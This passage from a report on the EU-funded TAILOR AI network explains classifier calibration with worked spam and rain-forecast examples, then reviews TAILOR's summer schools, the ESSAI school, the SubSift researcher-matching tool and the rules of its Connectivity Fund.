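Of 100 emails given a probability of 0.8, about 80 should therefore be spam. The count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 77 or 84 is no cause for concern, but a count of 65 means that the classifier is overconfident at 0.8.

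The error matters when someone acts on the number. Suppose that deleting a genuine email is four times as bad as letting a spam email through. If C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, the best policy is to delete an email when its probability of being spam is above

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

At exactly 0.8, deleting and delivering should result in the same loss. Deleting all 100 emails removes 20 genuine ones at a loss of 4 each, or 80 in total, and delivering them lets through 80 spam emails at a loss of 1 each. But if only 65 are spam, deleting them all results in a loss of 35 × 4 = 140, and delivering them results in a loss of 65. A user who trusted the classifier's 0.8 and deleted them would incur more than twice the loss of delivering them.

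Checking calibration is harder than it sounds, because a classifier may never give exactly the same probability twice. The usual answer is to group similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of positives. A chart of the two is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated classifier's points lie on its diagonal. The course uses eight rain forecasts to show how much the grouping matters:

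| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain? | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When the eight days are split into two groups of four, the forecaster looks perfect because the average forecasts, 25% and 75%, match how often it rained in each group. When each day is taken separately, every forecast is off, and the 40% forecast misses by 60 points. Large groups give steadier estimates but average away errors that small groups reveal. Eight days are too few for either grouping to be conclusive.

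A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who forecast a 50% chance of rain for all eight days would be perfectly calibrated, since it rained on four of them, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Flach and Perello Nieto then cover ways to repair a badly calibrated classifier. Platt scaling converts the classifier's scores with an S-shaped curve. When the scores are already probabilities, the curve pushes them away from the middle. It can therefore correct an underconfident classifier but not an overconfident one, and it will distort one that was already well calibrated. Beta calibration, which Flach helped to develop, is designed for scores between 0 and 1.

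Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores and averages neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. In the table, it rained after the 40% forecast but not after the 60% one, so both become 50%. The three lower forecasts become 0% and the three higher ones become 100%. These extremes are far too certain because the method needs more data than the table contains.

Calibration has several definitions when there are more than two classes. The weakest, which many recent papers use, covers only the probability of the most likely class. If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of flu, 20% of pneumonia and 10% of a cold, this definition covers only the 70%. A doctor deciding whether to order an X-ray needs the 20% to be right too. Flach and Perello Nieto warn that the weakest definition isn't enough when some mistakes are worse than others, and say that testing the strongest one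 in full generality is still an open problem.

The course does not cover language models, and its newest reference is from 2019. Students who want more detail can read the survey *Classifier calibration* (2023); TAILOR supported part of Flach's work on it.

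## The summer schools and the Connectivity Fund

TAILOR planned three summer schools and held four. It ran the first alone in 2021, and the second with the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), which already had its own school. The third and fourth were also the first two editions of the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI), which EurAI has continued every year since.

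| Year | Place | Programme | Reported turnout | TAILOR's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Zoom | 6 lectures over two days | No figure | Sole organiser |
| 2022 | Barcelona | More than 20 lectures and keynotes | No figure | Joint school with EurAI |
| 2023 | Ljubljana | 24 courses and 10 tutorials planned | Over 500 registered | Third school, joint with ESSAI |
| 2024 | Athens | 30 courses, 11 or 13 tutorials | No figure | Fourth school, joint with ESSAI |
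| 2025 | Bratislava | One week of courses | More than 200 students | None |
| 2026 | Vienna | 24 long courses, plus tutorials | Over 400 researchers | None |

### From Zoom to Barcelona

TAILOR had meant to hold the first school in Bologna in April 2021. With travel still impossible, it took place on Zoom on 23 and 24 September instead, free of charge. (In its list of deliverables, TAILOR still calls it the Bologna edition.)

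The timetable that TAILOR sent out that week gave almost equal time to trustworthiness on the first day and to learning, optimisation and reasoning on the second. In the six hours on trustworthiness, Heintz and Fosca Giannotti introduced its dimensions, Ruggieri lectured on discrimination, and Sokol and Flach covered tools that explain what a model does. On the second day, Luc De Raedt and colleagues had the longest slot, three hours on neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to logical rules. Andrea Orlandini then covered automated planning, and Neil Yorke-Smith covered simulating societies by programming many individuals and letting them interact. AI4Europe's *1st TAILOR Summer School* page lists the recordings, each under two hours, but not the number of participants.

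The second school, held from 13 to 17 June 2022, was the first in person. It was also the 19th Advanced Course on AI (ACAI), EurAI's school. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) hosted it, and the theme was explainable and trustworthy AI. UPC's *EurIA and TAILOR Summer School 2022* (2022) announced hands-on labs, short and long tutorials, and a doctoral consortium where students could discuss their theses.

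The lecturers came from a wider range of fields than in 2021. *Lecturers* (2022), a booklet from the university AI research centre IDEAI-UPC, lists Pompeu Casanovas, a law professor, and Elvira Oliva, who handled regulation for the credit company CRIF. Another lecturer, the roboticist Carme Torras, also writes science fiction, and one of her novels comes with teaching material on the ethics of technology.

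The most detailed account of the week is KInIT's *Experiences from the Joint EurAI Advanced Course on AI, TAILOR Summer School*, by Peter Pavlík, a doctoral student at the institute. Pavlík describes pitching a dissertation project to the consortium and getting "very valuable feedback" from its committee. The lectures gave an overview of explainable models, and the evenings included a choir concert and a chance to make new friends. This is one student's view, published by an employer that belonged to the network, but it suggests that the consortium gave students something that two days of Zoom lectures could not. KInIT could send three students through its TAILOR membership, but there is no published total of students for the school.

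### The merger in Ljubljana

In Barcelona the two schools had shared a site and some joint events but kept separate tracks. For 2023, EurAI and TAILOR combined them into one much larger event. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Slovenian press agency release an article about European Summer School on AI* (2023) describes this as a merger. TAILOR had planned its third school for Lancaster in April 2023, but it took place in Ljubljana in July, probably because the merged event had its own local organisers, led by the Slovenian AI society.

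The merged school kept the name ACAI for a set of invited tutorials. ESSAI (2023), the school's first website, dates ACAI to 1985, but the 2026 website gives 1989. The later date may be a mix-up with ESSLLI, a summer school on logic and language that began in 1989 and that ESSAI's founders used as their model.

ESSAI took its format from ESSLLI. Each course consists of five 90-minute sessions, one a day from Monday to Friday, so that students can study a subject in some depth. ESSAI's *Call for Course Proposals* invited proposals at three levels: foundational courses for people with no background in the subject, introductory courses for non-specialists, and advanced courses on current research. An international committee selected the courses. Lecturers were unpaid but received free registration and help with travel costs.

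The call listed eleven areas of AI and did not refer to the topic forest that Sokol and Flach had suggested as a guide for planning such schools. The list suited TAILOR better because, unlike the forest, it treated optimisation and trustworthy AI as separate areas.

The school planned 24 courses of five sessions each and ten ACAI tutorials of two 90-minute sessions each for 24 to 28 July, in seven parallel tracks. That made 140 sessions, or four a day in each track, so a student could complete at most four of the 24 courses. Students had a lot of choice, but without a shared curriculum the school couldn't give them a common foundation.

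The organisers had hoped for about 400 participants. On the opening day, the University of Ljubljana's *European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI & ACAI)* (2023) reported over 500 registrations from 42 countries, as well as 60 experts. People could still sign up to follow the courses remotely, so attendance in the lecture halls may have been different. The next year's website, ESSAI's *2nd European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also gives a figure of more than 500 and calls them all students.

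### How much was about trustworthiness

Judging by their titles, few of the summer school's courses were about trustworthy AI. The video archive *1st European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI)* (2023) lists 23 of the long courses, and two are clearly about trustworthiness. Tijl De Bie and Maarten Buyl taught fairness and privacy. Nina Narodytska, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva taught formal explainability, which uses logic to prove which features of a case were enough to produce the model's answer. Four others come close: two on uncertainty, one on verifying systems in which several agents interact, and one on explaining and repairing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. The ACAI tutorials were about AI in science, not trustworthiness.

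The remaining courses covered general AI topics, from robotics to image classification. Several served the other half of TAILOR's programme, which was combining learning, reasoning and optimisation. For instance, one traced the development of neurosymbolic AI, and another covered probabilistic models designed for reliable reasoning. A student could have put together a week on trustworthiness, provided the right courses didn't clash.

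The summer school's course on fairness and privacy has "synergies and conflicts" in its subtitle, so it covered the kind of conflict between requirements that the Handbook mostly leaves out. There was some demand for this topic. The recording has 558 views, more than any other from the school, and the next most viewed have 404 each.

### ESSAI from Athens to Vienna

The 2024 school in Athens ran from 15 to 26 July and ended about a month before TAILOR did. It was the fourth TAILOR summer school, although TAILOR's list of deliverables includes only three. VUB's *2nd European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI 2024)* (2024) lists 30 courses and 13 tutorials, while an ESSAI (2024) announcement lists 11 tutorials. The TAILOR school had no separate programme, but its students got free entry. On its registration page, ESSAI (2024) offered two free places to each TAILOR partner, or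 108 in total if all 54 had used them. EurAI separately offered 30 travel grants of 450 euros.

The 2025 summer school in Bratislava was the first edition without TAILOR. STVR's *When Bratislava Became Europe's AI Classroom* (2025), a report by Slovakia's public broadcaster, puts attendance at more than 200 students. The Ljubljana figure is much higher, but it counts registrations rather than attendance. Early registration for Bratislava cost 350 euros, and EurAI offered a limited number of grants to cover it, according to ESSAI's *3rd European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The programme still covered trustworthiness. KInIT's *ESSAI 2025* page describes a course on ethics and law that drew on the expert group's 2019 guidelines, its assessment list and the AI Act.

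Turnout was expected to recover in Vienna in July 2026, to over 400 researchers, according to *Europe's largest AI summer school starts in Vienna* (BMIMI, 2026), a press release from Austria's innovation ministry. *Call for Participation* (Šimkus, 2026), sent out in February, gives a tentative course list. Six of the 24 long courses on it pass the strict test applied to Ljubljana. Two have "trustworthy" in the title, and the other four are about fair and transparent decisions, interpretable deep learning, responsible use of decision trees, and aligning AI with what people want.

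Judging by titles, a crude measure, the share of courses on trustworthiness rose from about a tenth in 2023 to a quarter in 2026, two years after TAILOR ended. Interest in the subject had grown everywhere by then, so TAILOR deserves little credit for the rise. TAILOR's scientific thesis also reappeared under another name at the Vienna school, which included a summer school on "Bilateral AI". This approach combines symbolic knowledge with machine learning and has the Austrian government's support.

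TAILOR's clearest contribution is ESSAI. According to the 2023 call, the school built on TAILOR's initiatives, and its organisers counted TAILOR's school as one of its two predecessors. By 2026, the official history on ESSAI's Vienna website, *The European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence*, credited EurAI and ACAI but no longer mentioned TAILOR.

### SubSift, a tool for finding colleagues

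Organisers at several TAILOR conferences and one summer school used a program called SubSift to match people with similar research interests. Researchers at Bristol first built it to help conferences find suitable reviewers for hundreds of submitted papers (the name is short for "submission sifting"). For TAILOR, they extended it to compare any text with the titles of a person's publications in DBLP, a database of computer science papers. A user can paste in a project idea and get a list of TAILOR researchers ranked by how closely their publication titles match it.

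A later version explains each match with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that jointly produced it. Suppose the words "fairness" and "hospital" in a text together give a match of 0.5 with a researcher, while "fairness" alone would give 0.2 and "hospital" alone 0.1. If "fairness" is counted first, it adds 0.2, and if it is counted second, it adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives "hospital" 0.2, and the two values add up to 0.5. The user can then see that "fairness" contributed more to the match than "hospital".

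The Commission's Innovation Radar, which picks out promising results from EU projects, highlighted the tool in September 2023 (TAILOR's *News*). TAILOR hasn't reported whether anyone who met through SubSift later worked together.

The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. The schools were for new doctoral students, who have few or no published titles to match, though the later version partly deals with this by letting users upload their own data. Matching similar titles also leads to people who already work on the same thing, whereas TAILOR wanted to bring together specialists in learning, reasoning and optimisation, who often describe related problems in different words.

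### The rules of the Connectivity Fund

The Connectivity Fund supported research visits and workshops that linked TAILOR laboratories with others, for longer contact than a week-long summer school allows. The University of Bologna, a TAILOR partner, says the fund was meant to let the network grow and help more research groups raise their scientific level.

TAILOR's *Visit AI Labs across Europe* sets out the conditions for visits, which had to last between one and twelve months. Either the visitor or the host had to come from outside TAILOR, and the host laboratory had to write a letter of invitation. Applicants also had to live in Europe and show that they were active in AI, through publications or work on research projects. The second option allowed students who hadn't published yet to apply.

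TAILOR had three aims for visits:

- Scientific step-up: a young researcher gains experience and recognition by working in an excellent laboratory.
- Scientific influx: the visit brings expertise into TAILOR that the network doesn't have.
- Scientific alliance: the visit helps to align different European AI initiatives, such as two separately funded networks.

Step-up was the main one, and the rules describe the other two as ideal extras.

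Either side could host a workshop, but only participants from outside TAILOR could receive money. A workshop was supposed to tackle a big challenge in AI or organise a quick joint response to an unexpected development. The European Commission's *Call for applications* gives deadlines of 15 March, 15 July and 15 November each year, so a response could have had to wait up to four months for the next round.

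Three invented applications show how the rules worked. Elena, a doctoral student at a Bulgarian university outside TAILOR, has two publications and an invitation from Bristol to spend three months working on the calibration of medical classifiers. She is eligible, and her visit is a clear case of step-up. If she brings a method for handling rare diseases that is new to the network, the visit also counts as influx.

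The University of Pisa has invited Jonas, a doctoral student at Linköping, to visit for six months. He has more publications than Elena and a better proposal, but he is ineligible for the Connectivity Fund because Linköping and Pisa are both TAILOR partners. He can either find a host outside the network or ask about TAILOR's separate exchanges between partners.

Petra runs a laboratory in Croatia, also outside TAILOR, and wants to hold a workshop on testing hospital software. She expects 12 people from TAILOR and 18 from elsewhere, at a cost of 500 euros each. The fund could pay up to 9,000 euros for the 18 outsiders. The other 6,000 would have to come from the TAILOR participants' own budgets.

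The rule that stops Jonas makes sense for a fund meant to widen the network, but it is unclear how it applies to network members that weren't partners. CORDIS describes the fund as available to "all partners and network members", while the rules divide laboratories only into TAILOR and non-TAILOR. If members counted as TAILOR, a member could not have sent a student to a partner, which is probably the visit it would most have wanted.

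### The pandemic and the missing results

The pandemic disrupted the fund more than the rest of TAILOR's programme. Partners could write papers together online and hold a summer school on Zoom, but a visit of at least a month to another laboratory has no good substitute. In its report on the first 18 months, when nobody could travel, CORDIS said only that the fund should become more attractive in the next period, provided the pandemic did not resurge.

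The travel stop left the fund with 30 of the project's 48 months, and without the extra year it would have had 18. AI4Europe's *New projects funded by TAILOR Connectivity Fund* (2022) announced in June that TAILOR had funded a group of projects by doctoral students and researchers from across Europe on 15 April. The next deadline was 15 July for visits starting from 1 September, so applicants could start a visit about seven weeks after applying, which is quick for research funding.

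The Connectivity Fund's last application deadline was 30 April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund* page. TAILOR ended four months later, so applicants in that round had little time for a long visit.

It is much harder to say what the money achieved. The 2022 announcement gives no names, sums or number of awards, and refers readers to a list of projects on TAILOR's website. The Commission's call mentions a scientific board but doesn't name its members or explain how they ranked proposals. Neither the calls nor the CORDIS report gives the fund's total budget, and none of them describes what came of any visit or workshop. To judge the fund, one would need to know at least who went where, for how long, and whether visitor and host later published together.

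The CORDIS count of papers written jointly by partners doesn't help either, because a successful visit under the fund would usually have produced a paper by one partner and one outsider, which the count would not include.
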